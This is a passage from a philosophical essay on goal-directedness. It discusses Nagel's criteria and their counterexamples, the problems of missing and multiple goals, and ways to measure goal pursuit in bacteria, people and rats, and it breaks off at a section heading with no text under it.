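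This version excludes the marble but still includes some systems that few people would say have a goal. Suppose an island usually has about 500 rabbits and some foxes that eat them. If a mild spring adds 100 rabbits, more fox cubs survive, the foxes eat more rabbits, and the number falls back toward 500. If a disease kills 100, some foxes starve and the rabbits recover. The system is plastic and persistent with respect to a population of 500. A fence could also cut the link between the two populations, allowing any number of rabbits to live beside any number of foxes. The system therefore meets the definition, yet hardly anyone would say that the island aims at 500 rabbits.

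One response is to accept that the island of foxes and rabbits is goal-directed. Tugby thinks the water cycle and the rock cycle might well be, and someone who agrees has little reason to exclude the island. But the island is a more serious problem than the marble for a critic who wanted the independence condition to separate regulators from other equilibria, because the island's parts and their connections are as separate as those of an engine and its governor.

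### Value, degree or elimination

Bedau concluded that no condition on a system's causes and effects would solve the problem, because the behavior of marbles and pendulums lacks value. Their return to equilibrium usually does no one any good, while a woodpecker benefits from finding grubs and an engine's users benefit from its steady speed. He regarded value as necessary for a goal but not sufficient. He also allowed that the behavior need not actually be of value if someone believed or intended that it would be.

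Bedau's evidence is a thought experiment about an animal that keeps its balance with an organ shaped like a marble in a bowl, which works properly when the marble is at the bottom. The marble moves just as it would in a kitchen bowl, but its return to the bottom helps the animal stay upright. Bedau thought that the organ is clearly part of a goal-directed system, and that this benefit explains why it differs from the kitchen bowl. He rejected the suggestion that the difference is only that the organ belongs to a larger and more complex system, since a complicated solar system could also contain a simple equilibrium without having any goal.

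The example makes a good case that the marble has acquired a function, but having a function is different from having a goal. Tugby's examples are coat pegs and fridge magnets, which have functions when people use them but are too simple to be goal-directed. The marble in the organ may be like a coat peg, and the goal of staying upright may belong to the animal. If so, a definition still has to explain what gives the animal its goal, and the animal's other organs regulate things in ways that the marble does not.

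Adding value to the definition helps with the island, since a population of 500 is not obviously good for any particular rabbit or fox. But Nagel and Sommerhoff wanted a description that a biologist could check by measurement, and a theorist who adds value must first decide what is good for a plant or a woodpecker. Bedau argued that what is good for an organism can be a matter of fact, because water makes a plant healthier whatever anyone thinks about it. He contrasted the plant with the vortex in a draining bathtub, which needs a supply of water to continue but has no interests that the water could serve. He acknowledged that explaining this difference would require a theory of value, which he did not try to provide.

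Nagel could also have said that the marble has a goal, but only to a small degree. Tugby asks why he did not, since he already held that directive organization comes in degrees. A marble recovers only from pushes within the bowl, whereas a homing missile copes with many kinds of disturbance. But Nagel's measure, the range of variations for which a system can compensate, doesn't guarantee that the marble ranks lower. A marble in a deep bowl returns after almost any push, while a thermostat with a small furnace may be unable to cope with one open window. The marble ranks lower only if the measure also counts different kinds of disturbance. Bedau adds that if every equilibrium is a goal, a defective regulator has the wrong goal. A thermostat that has slipped and holds the room at 15 degrees would be achieving its goal, even though its owner set it to 20.

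Garson (2008), in *Function and Teleology*, blames the "conceptual shortcomings" of such analyses for philosophers' loss of interest in goal-directedness. Nagel was less certain of the boundary between goal-directed and other systems than his critics' examples might suggest. In a passage from his 1961 book, quoted by Suppes, he observed that people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed, and that scientists reclassified some systems as they came to understand the physics. He left open whether the current division always had an objective basis, or whether the same system could often be classified either way, depending on how someone looked at it.

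In *On Biological Function*, the philosopher Bohang Chen (2022) examines eliminativism, the view that biologists could do without the language of functions, and reads Nagel as an eliminativist. On this reading, Nagel thought that teleological terms were left over from a human way of seeing nature and that biologists could replace them with descriptions of causes and effects. Chen also distinguishes describing how biologists use such terms from recommending how they should use them. A counterexample such as the rubber-band pendulum can refute a description by showing that people do not use the word "goal" that way, but it cannot refute a recommendation.

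This reading makes the failure of the independence condition less damaging, though it doesn't explain why Nagel defended the condition so carefully in 1977. If he meant only to replace teleological terms, he did not need to exclude the marble in a bowl. A biologist can record how the kidneys and muscles respond when the blood's water content rises or falls, and how large a disturbance they can handle, without deciding whether the marble has a goal.

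## Can goals be read off behavior when the goal is missing or several goals fit?

A man wakes during a power cut and gropes on the bedside table for matches. He sweeps his hand from side to side, reaches around the lamp and tries the drawer. He has forgotten that he used the last match a week ago. Anyone watching would say he is looking for matches, but there are none for his hand to approach.

Richard Taylor raised the problem of missing goals in his 1950 exchange with Rosenblueth and Wiener. The philosopher Israel Scheffler developed it in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959) and *The Anatomy of Inquiry* (1963). The objection is that a relation can logically hold only between things that exist, so the man's hand can't be any distance from matches that don't exist.

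This is a serious problem for the 1943 paper, which defined a goal by a correlation with another object or event. The man's hand reaches only the lamp and the drawer, so the definition gives him either the wrong goal or none. Taylor noted that "correlated" can also mean that things of one kind regularly accompany things of another. In that sense, groping on bedside tables might be correlated with matches because it has often led to them, even if it fails tonight. But some kinds of search have never succeeded. Nineteenth-century astronomers looked for Vulcan, a planet they believed orbited closer to the Sun than Mercury, but which does not exist.

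Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow also held that reaching a goal requires "signals from the goal" at some time. The qualification "at some time" helps their account cover a salmon whose home stream has dried up, since the stream gave off its odors when the fish was young. It does not help with the search for Vulcan, because the planet did not exist and so never sent any signals. Teleological behavior, in the paper's sense, requires such signals throughout, but the groping man receives signals only from the furniture, not from his goal.

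If a goal is whatever sends the guiding signals, a missile can't pursue the wrong target. A missile that turns away from an aircraft to follow a decoy flare would have the flare as its goal, and hitting the flare would count as a success.

### Goals as states

Braithwaite's account avoids part of this difficulty because it treats a goal as the condition in which a chain of events ends, rather than as an object. The man's goal is then to have matches in his hand. That condition does not exist yet, but neither does a temperature of 20 degrees when a thermostat starts the furnace. The variancy of the man's behavior, the set of circumstances in which it would reach the goal, includes those in which there are matches in the drawer. Similarly, the astronomers would have seen Vulcan if it had been there.

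Impossible goals are harder to accommodate. For centuries, people tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compass. Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that this is impossible. No circumstances lead to success, so the variancy is empty. Dividing any given angle into three equal parts with the same tools is also impossible, so its variancy is empty too. Braithwaite's measure therefore cannot distinguish a person attempting one from a person attempting the other.

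Behavior can also fail to reach a goal that exists and is attainable. Scheffler imagined a dog trapped in a cave, pawing at the door. The door is there, and being outside is an ordinary state for a dog, but if nobody opens the door, the dog never gets out. The philosopher Lowell Nissen, whom Tugby quotes, called theories like Braithwaite's "trial and success" theories. They let an observer assign a goal to a kind of behavior after seeing it reach that goal by various routes, but they do not explain how behavior can be directed at something it rarely or never achieves.

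Scheffler saw that Braithwaite could stop requiring the behavior to reach its goal, but then something else has to determine what the goal is. Suppose a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and nothing comes out. Its crouching fits the hypothesis that it is after a mouse, but also the hypothesis that it is after a bird. Scheffler called this the difficulty of multiple goals.

### Why success does not single out one goal

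The same difficulty arises when behavior succeeds. Suppose an experimenter starts a system in every state of some set, disturbs it in various ways, and finds that every path ends in the goal set *G*. Let *H* be any larger set that contains *G*. Every path that ends in *G* also ends in *H*, so the system reaches *H* from the same starting points and despite the same disturbances. This also holds for any condition that always accompanies *G*, because the states that satisfy it include all of *G*.

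Many candidate goals can fit the same behavior. Suppose a room can have any whole-number temperature from 10 to 29 degrees, and a thermostat always brings it back to 20. Every set of temperatures that contains 20 is then a candidate goal, including "20 or 27" and "any even number." There are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, such sets, because each of the other 19 temperatures can be included or left out.

Nagel's criterion of persistence rules out a few candidate goals, since it counts only disturbances that would otherwise take the system out of its goal state. The set of all 20 possible temperatures is not a goal, because no change can take the room out of it. But if an open window would otherwise cool the room to 12 degrees, that is outside both "20 degrees" and "20 or 27 degrees", so the furnace's response fits either goal.

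An observer could instead choose the smallest set in which all the paths end, which here contains only 20. But then the goal is wherever the system ends up. Tugby discusses Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that tries to kill but regularly misses its aim and only wounds. The smallest set that describes its results contains wounded prey and no dead prey, so by this rule wounding would be its goal and it would never fail.

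Choosing the smallest set also can't distinguish between conditions that always occur together. Suppose a mercury thermometer hangs on the wall of the room, and its column rises 3 millimeters for each degree, to 60 millimeters at 20 degrees. When the room cools, the column falls, and the furnace then restores both. "The room is at 20 degrees" and "the column is 60 millimeters long" are true in exactly the same states, so neither set of states is smaller.

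Experiments can separate some of these conditions by changing one without the other.

| Experiment | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Someone warms the thermometer's bulb by hand until the column reaches 75 millimeters | The furnace runs as before | The thermostat is not regulating the column |
| Someone puts a lamp beside the thermostat, which warms its metal strip but not the room | The furnace stays off and the room goes cold | The thermostat responds to the room only through the strip |

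The first experiment rules out the column as the goal. The second might seem to rule out the room too, and to show that the thermostat's goal is a strip at 20 degrees. The owner of the house would say that the goal is a warm room and that the lamp has interfered with the thermostat. More experiments with lamps won't settle this, because on either description the furnace will respond to the strip's temperature.

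Biologists face the same choice with real animals. Okasha discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton, which change depth during the day. Wright thought experiments with artificial light could show that the plankton's goal is a constant level of light, even though the benefit of the behavior was a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha points out that light is the main cue for the movement, but the benefit is probably something that varies with light, such as safety from predators. If an experimenter's lamp sends the plankton deeper when no fish are nearby, they may have succeeded in keeping their light constant or responded mistakenly to a danger that wasn't there. The experiment shows that light controls their movement, but not whether constant light is their goal or only a sign that they have reached it.

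### What the cat would have done

A natural way to identify the goal of behavior that fails is to consider what the system would do in other circumstances. On this view, the dog in the cave wants to get out because it would leave if someone opened the door, and the cat at the mousehole is after a mouse because it would pursue and catch one if one appeared. Such statements can be true even if the behavior never succeeds, and an observer can make them without using words like "goal" or "want."

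Scheffler objected that the cat would also go to a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it was not crouching there for cream. Inferring goals from hypothetical behavior therefore yields too many goals. Tugby argues that it can also yield too few. Suppose the cat's owner would offer the cat salmon, which it prefers to mice, as soon as a mouse appeared. The cat would then not catch the mouse, even though it had been waiting for one. In similar examples from Nissen, one person intends to unlock a door but would give up at the sight of an intimidating lock, and another intends to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle immediately.

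Tugby compares these cases to a debate about dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass, and considers a repair that the philosopher David Lewis proposed in that debate. For the cat, the repair is to consider what would happen if a mouse appeared and the cat's relevant psychological and physical properties stayed the same for long enough. This handles the salmon case, because the salmon changes what the cat wants. It doesn't handle the cream case or the case of Ehring's bird, which keeps all its properties and still only wounds its prey.

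Andrew Woodfield suggested asking what would happen if there were no obstacles, but it is hard to say what an obstacle is. A complete list would never end. If an obstacle is instead anything that prevents the outcome, the claim is only that the cat would catch a mouse unless something prevented it. As Tugby points out, this is trivially true, so it can't help define a goal.

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, drawing on work by Charles Taylor, gives a different rule in *Cognitive ethology*. He starts with animals whose build and situation mean that a certain act would soon lead to a result *G*. If *G* is an animal's goal, the animal reliably performs whatever act would lead to *G*, as long as it is physically able to. For example, an animal whose goal is eating will kill or climb when doing so would lead to eating.

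This rule can exclude goals that are too broad. Suppose someone proposes that the animal's goal is "eating or getting wet." When the animal stands beside a pond, it could achieve that goal by jumping in. If it does not jump, the proposal is wrong, even though all its hunts end in eating and so fit the proposal.

But the rule also accepts goals that are too narrow. An animal that climbs for any food will climb whenever climbing leads to berries, so eating berries passes as its goal. An observer could exclude this goal by requiring the animal to perform an act *only* when the act leads to the goal. Eating berries would then fail, because the animal also climbs for nuts. But the same requirement excludes catching a mouse as the goal of the cat at the empty mousehole, because crouching there does not lead to a mouse. Allowing occasional exceptions would not cover an animal that usually fails.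 Saying that the cat crouches when it *believes* crouching will lead to a mouse would allow for failure, but it would add a mental state to the definition.

Conditions that always occur together remain a problem. If every act that leads to eating also leads to a fuller stomach, the animal's choice of acts cannot show which of the two is its goal. Okasha grants that considering hypothetical behavior may help, but thinks it is better to give up identifying goals from behavior alone and look at what goes on inside the system.

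### Wright's "because"

The bowl of cream shows what would draw the cat away from the mousehole, but not why the cat is there. In *Teleological Explanations* (1976), Wright built the second question into his definition. Behavior *B* occurs for the sake of a goal *G* if it meets two conditions:

1. *B* tends to bring about *G*.
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

Crouching at mouseholes tends to bring a cat within reach of mice, and cats do it because of that tendency. It does not tend to produce cream, so cream is not the goal. It also tends to produce stiff legs, but the cat does not crouch because of that. The second condition therefore excludes by-products. It also excludes artificial goals such as "a mouse or stiff legs," because the stiff legs do not help explain the crouching. It excludes the column of mercury too, because the furnace would burn the same way if someone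 took the thermometer off the wall.

Wright's definition also allows for behavior that fails to reach its goal. Crouching at mouseholes can tend to lead to catching mice even if this particular hole is empty, just as a good treatment may not cure a particular patient.

The definition explains a thing's origin partly by its consequences, a pattern Wright called a consequence-etiology. In *Function and Teleology*, Garson explains how this can work without backward causation when things of the same kind occur repeatedly. Earlier ones had an effect that helped them persist or produce later ones. For example, if crouching has brought a cat mice before, the cat learns to crouch again.

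Nissen rejected this analysis in *Wright on teleological descriptions of goal-directed behavior* (1983). He argued that it does not remove the threat of backward causation for nonhuman behavior. Wright thought that people extend such descriptions by metaphor from intentional human action to animals, but Nissen argued that the analysis does not fit even human action. There is good reason to doubt that it does, since people often do something because they believe it will work, and the belief has the same influence whether or not it is true.

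Nissen also argued that Wright could not account for behavior toward an impossible goal when the goal does not require that behavior. An inventor who fits magnets to a wheel to make it turn forever seems to be such a case. The inventor is plainly trying to achieve perpetual motion, but fitting the magnets has no tendency to produce it, so the behavior does not meet Wright's first condition.

The word "because" in Wright's second condition is also ambiguous, since it can refer to the present mechanism or to its history. The goal depends on which is meant. A furnace burns from minute to minute because burning warms the thermostat's strip, but it also burns because burning warms the room, which is why someone installed the thermostat. Even the history may not settle what the goal is. If every mouse the cat has caught was also a small animal that smelled of mice, its past success explains its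 hunting equally well whether its goal is mice or small animals that smell of mice.

### Markers

Wright's account does not explain how an animal recognizes when its behavior is likely to succeed. Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, argue that actions depend on markers, which are physical things that indicate when an action is needed or should end. On their account, goals and environmental events do not themselves start and stop actions.

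Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, which are cell fragments, form a clot when a blood vessel is damaged, but they have no receptor for injury itself. Injury exposes them to the protein collagen, and they respond to a repeated sequence of three amino acids in it (glycine, proline and hydroxyproline). Injuries vary greatly, but this short sequence is always the same, so a receptor can detect it quickly.

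A marker can also end an action. The goal of feeding is to nourish the body's tissues, but nutrients can take several hours to reach them. An animal that ate until its tissues had enough would eat far too much. Mammals stop earlier, in response to several hormones and to the stretching of the stomach and small intestine. McDougall's test takes an animal's goal to be whatever result ends its activity, so by this test an animal might seem to eat in order to stretch its stomach.

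Markers solve much of the missing-goal problem. The cat can respond to a smell around the mousehole after the mouse has gone, so the signals that guide its behavior need not come from the goal. Markers also explain why behavior goes wrong. Fatty deposits in an artery can expose the same amino-acid sequence that an injury does, and the resulting clot may block the artery. Other species exploit this kind of error. The Venus flytrap gives off an odor like that of food and eats the flies that follow it.

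The supposed planet Vulcan remains a difficulty. Astronomers inferred that it existed from an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, which Einstein's theory of gravity later explained without an extra planet. Hill and colleagues require a marker to be either a feature of the thing it indicates or systematically associated with it. Since Vulcan did not exist, the irregularity could not be a marker for it. The astronomers still treated the irregularity as a sign of Vulcan, and explaining what that means requires an account of their beliefs.

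An observer also can't use markers to tell which of several goals an animal has. Hill and colleagues count something as a marker only in relation to an object that the organism's behavior is already directed toward for the sake of a particular goal, so the observer must know the goal before identifying the marker. In the thermostat, the strip's temperature is a marker if the goal is a warm room, but it is the goal itself if the thermostat is only regulating the strip.

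The behavior of platelets also fits more than one goal. A clot on a fatty deposit is a mistake if their goal is to prevent dangerous bleeding, but a success if it is to form clots wherever they meet the amino-acid sequence. Hill and colleagues choose the first goal because they start from goals that keep an organism alive, such as getting food and fighting infection. This gives clotting a definite goal, but one that depends on what the animal needs as well as on what its platelets do. The same approach would not settle the goal of a thermostat, which is not alive.

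## Can goal-directedness be measured?

Researchers have turned the philosophers' criteria into measurements in several ways. They have scored the path an animal takes toward a goal, disturbed a variable to see whether the animal holds it steady, and spoiled a reward to see whether the animal still works for it. These methods can give different answers about the same animal.

### Scoring a path

In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) developed two scores for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, without trying to define goal-directedness. They measure persistence by how much more often than chance a system moves toward its goal from wherever a disturbance has left it. They measure plasticity by how little the system's path lengthens when it starts farther away.

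To score persistence, an observer records the system's position at regular intervals and counts the total number of moves, *N*, and the number that bring it closer to the goal, *G*. Even a system that moves at random gets closer on some share of its moves, *R*, so the formula corrects for this:

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

A system that always moves closer to its goal scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. On an open line, *R* is 0.5, but walls and corners change *R* by limiting the available moves.

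To measure plasticity, the observer plots path length against starting distance over many runs, fits a straight line, and divides 1 by the line's slope. A system that always goes straight to its goal scores 1. If every extra centimeter of starting distance adds 2 centimeters to the path, the score is 0.5.

Lee and McShea applied the scores to recordings of *E. coli* in a channel where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily along its length. The bacteria alternate straight runs with tumbles that turn them in a random new direction, and their runs are longer when the concentration is rising. In most parts of the channel, about 52 percent of their half-second moves were toward higher concentration, for a persistence of about 0.04. To measure plasticity, Lee and McShea drew an arbitrary goal line across the channel, at 300 on a scale from 0 to 1,022. The slope was 1.401, which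 gives a plasticity score of 0.714. With the line at 100, the score was 0.502.

They also asked a person to find a heat source under a metal plate by touch, moving one finger along the lines of a grid. In 40 runs, 89 of the 136 moves that began between one and two grid units from the source brought the finger closer. That is 65 percent, compared with 38 percent expected by chance, so persistence at that distance was 0.44. Persistence was significantly higher within about four units of the source, where the person could feel the heat, than farther away. Plasticity was only 0.176, because each extra unit of starting distance added nearly six steps to the search.

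Lee and McShea concluded that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and has at least two partly independent dimensions. The person's varying persistence supports the first conclusion. For the second, they noted that the bacteria had low persistence and high plasticity, while the person had the reverse. This evidence is weaker, since they also warned against comparing species tested in such different conditions.

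The bacteria's two scores are also hard to reconcile. If a bacterium makes 100 moves of equal length, 52 toward the goal and 48 away, it gets 4 units closer. It therefore travels 25 units for each unit of starting distance, which gives a plasticity of 0.04, the same as its persistence. The reported plasticity scores are more than ten times higher, probably because the analysis included only bacteria that reached the line during the recording and so left out most of those that wandered. Lee and McShea acknowledged this selection but saw no reason for it to bias the slope. The two scores can differ when moves are unequal or oblique. For example, someone who approaches a goal in fine zigzags has high persistence but low plasticity.

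A marble released on the side of a bowl of thick syrup would slide straight to the bottom and score perfectly on both measures. Lee and McShea can accept this because they set no minimum score for a system to count as goal-directed.

### Disturbing a variable

William Powers, an American physicist and engineer, devised a test for discovering an organism's goal. In *Living Control Systems*, a collection of papers first published between 1960 and 1988, he argued that organisms act to control what they perceive. A driver who wants to go 65 miles an hour presses the pedal harder on a hill and eases off on the way down. The driver moves the pedal to keep the speedometer reading the same. Pressing the pedal also makes the engine louder and burns more fuel, but the driver does nothing to correct those effects.

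Powers's test for the controlled variable relies on this difference:

1. Guess which variable the organism is controlling.
2. Disturb it, and calculate how much it would vary if the organism's actions were unrelated to the disturbance.
3. Measure how much it actually varies.
4. If it varies about as much as expected, guess again. If it varies much less, check that the control stops when the organism can no longer sense the variable.

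In one experiment, a person moved a handle that affected four cursors on a screen, while the computer pushed each cursor up and down at random. The person chose one cursor and held it steady. The table gives invented numbers for a simpler case with two cursors, where each cursor's position is the sum of the handle's position and the computer's push on that cursor.

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
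| Handle | −5 | 3 | 5 | −3 |
| Disturbance to cursor A | 6 | −4 | −4 | 2 |
| **Position of cursor A** | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Disturbance to cursor B | 3 | 5 | −3 | −5 |
| **Position of cursor B** | −2 | 8 | 2 | −8 |

The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is 17 for the handle and 18 for the disturbance to A. If the two were unrelated, A's variance would be 35, but it is only 1. For B, the expected variance is 17 + 17 = 34, and the actual variance is also 34. Powers combined the two figures in a stability factor:

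*S* = 1 − √(expected variance / actual variance)

This gives −4.9 for A and 0 for B, so the person is controlling A. In Powers's experiments, the controlled cursor typically scored between −4 and −9.

The handle's movements have no correlation with the position of A, the cursor the person is watching and controlling, but a correlation of 0.71 with B. Real data show the same pattern. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* reports a run with one cursor in which the handle had a correlation of −0.996 with the disturbance, which the person could not see, and only 0.179 with the cursor. An experimenter looking for the stimulus that best predicted the hand's movements would have dismissed the cursor as irrelevant.

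Powers applied the same analysis to a rat that presses a lever for food, with the rate of food as the controlled variable. If the rat keeps that rate at 2 pellets a minute and each pellet takes 10 presses, it will press 20 times a minute. If the experimenter requires 20 presses per pellet, it will press 40 times a minute. If the experimenter adds 1 free pellet a minute, the rat will press half as often, and if the experimenter adds 2, it will stop. Powers cited evidence that free food does reduce pressing.

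### Spoiling the reward

A rat that gets free food might press a lever less simply because it is less hungry. To test whether rats press because of what pressing produces, Adams and Dickinson changed the value of the food away from the lever. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), they trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the rest of the experiment. For some rats, Adams and Dickinson paired the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which made the rats ill, and these rats came to eat fewer pellets. Other rats also ate pellets and became ill, but at separate times. When both groups got the lever again, without any pellets, the rats that associated the pellets with illness pressed less.

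The pellets had to be left out of the test because otherwise the rats could have learned during it that pressing now led to something nasty. The illness had also never followed a press. If training had only built a habit of pressing at the sight of the lever, as Hull's theory suggests, the two groups should have pressed equally. The rats apparently combined two things they had learned separately: that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad.

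The lecture slides *minor action puzzle* quote Anthony Dickinson's 1985 remark that "the laboratory rat fits the teleological [goal-directed] model." They also quote his later comment that some lever pressing continued after the devaluation. He and his colleagues suspected that this pressing was habitual. In this literature, "goal-directed" excludes habits, so the term is narrower than it was for Nagel.

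Dickinson and Pérez, in *Actions and Habits*, state two criteria for goal-directed action. Under the desire criterion, the action must depend on the animal's wanting the outcome, which experimenters test by changing the outcome's value, for example by pairing food with illness. Under the belief criterion, the action must also depend on a belief that it causes the outcome, so the change in value must affect the action through that belief. This second criterion matters because illness could also reduce the action by making the whole box unpleasant, or by making anything associated with the food less attractive.

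One way to check for the causal connection is to teach a rat two actions with different rewards. Balleine and colleagues describe an experiment by Robert Rescorla in which rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After one food was paired with illness, the rats less often performed the action that had produced that food. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes another check, in which the reward is given whether or not the animal acts. Animals then perform the action less, which suggests that they keep track of whether the action affects the reward.

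The results can still be hard to interpret. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for sugar water. They then used lithium to make the rats ill, giving it to half of them immediately after they drank the sugar water and to the other half six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the drink. The two groups had performed at similar rates in training. In a test without sugar water the next day, the rats given lithium immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

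In a second experiment, rats that tasted the sugar water again after their illness performed the first action less than rats that got only plain water, which suggests that this action was not a habit, though it might look like one. It seems the rats had to taste the sugar water to learn that they no longer liked it. Balleine and colleagues attributed the drop in the second action to a different process, in which events close to a reward become more or less attractive by association. If they are right, a drop in responding does not always show that an action meets the belief criterion, nor does the lack of a drop always show that it is a habit.

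### A moth and a habit

Suppose a moth flies to a lamp, and a rat keeps pressing a lever for food out of habit after it has come to associate the food with illness. Applying the methods to these two behaviors would probably give the following descriptions.

| Method | Moth flying to a lamp | Habitual lever press |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and McShea's scores | High if the moth flies fairly directly | High for the rat's path to the lever |
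| Powers's test | The moth may be controlling the balance of light between its eyes | The rat may be controlling the movement of the lever, but not the supply of food |
| Devaluation | The standard test does not apply | Not goal-directed |

Lee and McShea mention moths as an example of a graded response to a goal, though they did not measure any. Their scores would show how directly a moth approaches a lamp, whatever the mechanism. Powers's test could reveal more about the mechanism. If an experimenter shades one side of the moth and it turns until both eyes receive equal light, it is controlling that balance, as Loeb thought many insects do, and reaching the lamp could be a side effect.

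Devaluation requires a learned action whose outcome the experimenter can withhold during the test. The lamp both guides the moth and is the outcome, so removing it would also remove the guidance. *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough*, a paper on animal welfare, points out that even bacteria can show preferences through hard-wired responses. It recommends a test in which the experimenter first rewards an arbitrary action, such as circling one way, and later rewards the reverse, to see whether the animal can switch. A moth that could learn to circle left to switch on a lamp, and then learn to circle right instead, would be doing more than steering by light.

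The habitual rat may cross the box efficiently and press harder if someone stiffens the lever, so it has a goal by Braithwaite and Nagel's standards. It fails the devaluation test because its pressing no longer depends on whether it wants the food. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains that repetition can turn an action into a habit, which the animal performs without the goal in memory. A movement can therefore change from goal-directed to habitual while following the same path.

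### Choosing a candidate goal

The experimenter must propose a goal before measuring anything with any of these methods. Behavior that fits several goals is therefore still a problem, though more serious for some methods than for others.

Lee and McShea acknowledge that an observer has to know where the goal is, but they wanted to compare systems whose goals people already agree on. Their scores would be a poor guide to an unknown goal. The bacteria's plasticity was higher for the line at 300 than for the line at 100, but the experimenters had drawn both lines on their own map. The bacteria also cannot digest the chemical used as the attractant, so the scores do not show whether their goal was food or the chemical itself.

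Powers treated a proposed controlled variable as a hypothesis that the test can reject. In a demonstration described in *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a person secretly chooses one of three cursors to control with a handle, and a computer identifies it as the one that correlates least with the handle. In a related program by the psychologist Richard Marken, the computer can identify the number a person has chosen to control even when the person moves it in a figure eight, so that it wanders as much as the others.

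However, the computer chooses from a list of variables, and the right one may not be on it. When Powers asked people to control some other aspect of the four-cursor display, they could keep two cursors level with each other while both wandered up and down. A tester who checked only the position of each cursor would have missed this. Powers counted at least 16 aspects that a person could control with the one handle. His theory also holds that a system can control only what it senses. This favors the view that a thermostat with a lamp beside it is regulating the temperature of its metal strip, even if its owner wants a warm room.

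Devaluation can help show which outcome an animal is pursuing when several always occur together. If every press produces a pellet and a click from the feeder, watching the rat cannot show which one it is pressing for. Pairing the pellet with illness can devalue it without devaluing the click, so a drop in pressing is evidence that the rat was pressing at least partly for the pellet. If pressing continues, the rat may be pressing for the click or out of habit, or the treatment may have been too weak. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* warns that devaluation with lithium is often incomplete, so experimenters also need to check that the rat has stopped wanting the food.

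## Is a goal a real feature of a system, and must something inside represent it?

If rats stop pressing a lever once they associate its food with illness, they were apparently pressing it to get the food. This is evidence that the rats had a goal, but it doesn't settle what having a goal consists in. The goal could be a desire in the rat, an instruction in its genes, or a matter of how its parts work together. In "Teleology Revisited", Ernest Nagel called these the intentional view, the program view and the system-property view. He defended the third, which is the basis of his criteria of plasticity and persistence.

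### Wanting, programs and organization

On the intentional view, the clearest case of a goal is a person who wants something and acts to get it. Andrew Woodfield, who took this view in 1976, thought people also apply a broader concept of a goal to any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Okasha reports Nagel's counterexample of a tadpole developing into a frog. Whatever represents the adult frog inside a tadpole is presumably a complicated arrangement of genetic material, which Nagel thought didn't resemble a desire or a belief in any useful sense. Okasha agrees about the tadpole, but thinks Woodfield may still be right that biologists who attribute goals are partly anthropomorphizing.

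The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr held the program view. He called a process teleonomic if an evolved program guides it to an end point, where it stops. By a program he mainly meant a set of instructions in DNA. Genes alone fix a closed program, while an animal can add to an open one by learning, as a salmon does when it learns the smell of its stream. Because the program exists before the process begins, nothing has to act backward in time. Mayr accepted that negative feedback often makes a process more accurate, but he thought the program made the process goal-directed. He put falling rocks and cooling iron in a separate class of "teleomatic" processes, which reach an end by following physical laws.

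Nagel objected that the program view includes too much. Evolution has programmed the knee jerk, yet Nagel did not think it had a goal. He also argued that Mayr could not consistently exclude automatic processes and still include the workings of a clock, as Mayr wanted to. Nagel's main objection was that nobody can see the program that controls a process. People judge from behavior that a bird is building a nest, and Nagel thought such judgments were reliable, so he looked for a definition in terms of behavior.

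Okasha answers that how people detect a goal does not settle what a goal is. People may recognize gold by its color and weight, but a metal is gold because of the number of protons in its atoms. Similarly, an observer could discover a bird's goal by watching it even if the goal consisted in something hidden inside the bird.

This answers Nagel's main objection but not the knee-jerk example. Okasha rejects the program view for a different reason. He doubts that genes amount to a program, because they react to their surroundings. In many turtles, for example, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes a male or a female. If the program contained an instruction for each temperature, as Mayr could say, the nest would help to direct development, and it would seem arbitrary to call only the genes a program.

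### Do goal-directed processes have anything in common?

Nagel and Mayr both assumed that goal-directed processes form a natural kind, a group whose members share a nature that scientists can discover, as samples of gold do. Okasha gives three reasons to doubt this. Biologists outside neuroscience and psychology seldom use the term "goal-directed," though they routinely use "function." The processes also work in very different ways, so a biologist who learns how a salamander regrows a leg learns nothing about how a salmon finds its stream. Finally, psychologists have evidence that people tend, from an early age, to see purposes where there are none.

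Okasha suggests that a firefly's mating display, a tadpole's metamorphosis and an immune system's production of T cells may have in common only that they remind people of someone pursuing a goal or designing something to achieve one. If so, people project goals onto nature instead of discovering them there.

The psychological evidence is the weakest of the three reasons. People also tend to see faces in clouds, but that does not show that there are no faces. The variety of mechanisms is not decisive, since pendulum clocks and quartz watches work differently and both keep time. A better test is whether findings about one goal-directed process also hold for others, and sometimes they do. A correction that arrives too late can make a steering machine overshoot by more each time, and the same mathematics applies to a thermostat. But it applies only to processes that work by feedback, so it excludes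 the snake's strike. Processes that work by feedback may form a natural kind, narrower than the one Nagel and Mayr had in mind.

The projection view also needs at least one real case of goal pursuit, because people cannot liken a tadpole to someone pursuing a goal unless they know what pursuing a goal is like. Okasha assumes that human beings have goals. The ethologist David McFarland denied even this, calling the belief that human actions are goal-directed a delusion produced by natural selection.

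Okasha thinks that goals can be objective only if goal-directed processes share some internal feature. His best candidate is an internal representation of the goal state that helps cause the process. For example, a system might compare this representation with its actual state and then act to reduce the difference. The representation need not be conscious, since cognitive scientists attribute unconscious representations to parts of organisms. This account would explain why deliberate human action counts as goal-directed even though people often give up or change their minds instead of persisting. If there is no shared internal feature, Okasha would accept the projection view.

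### What would a thermostat represent?

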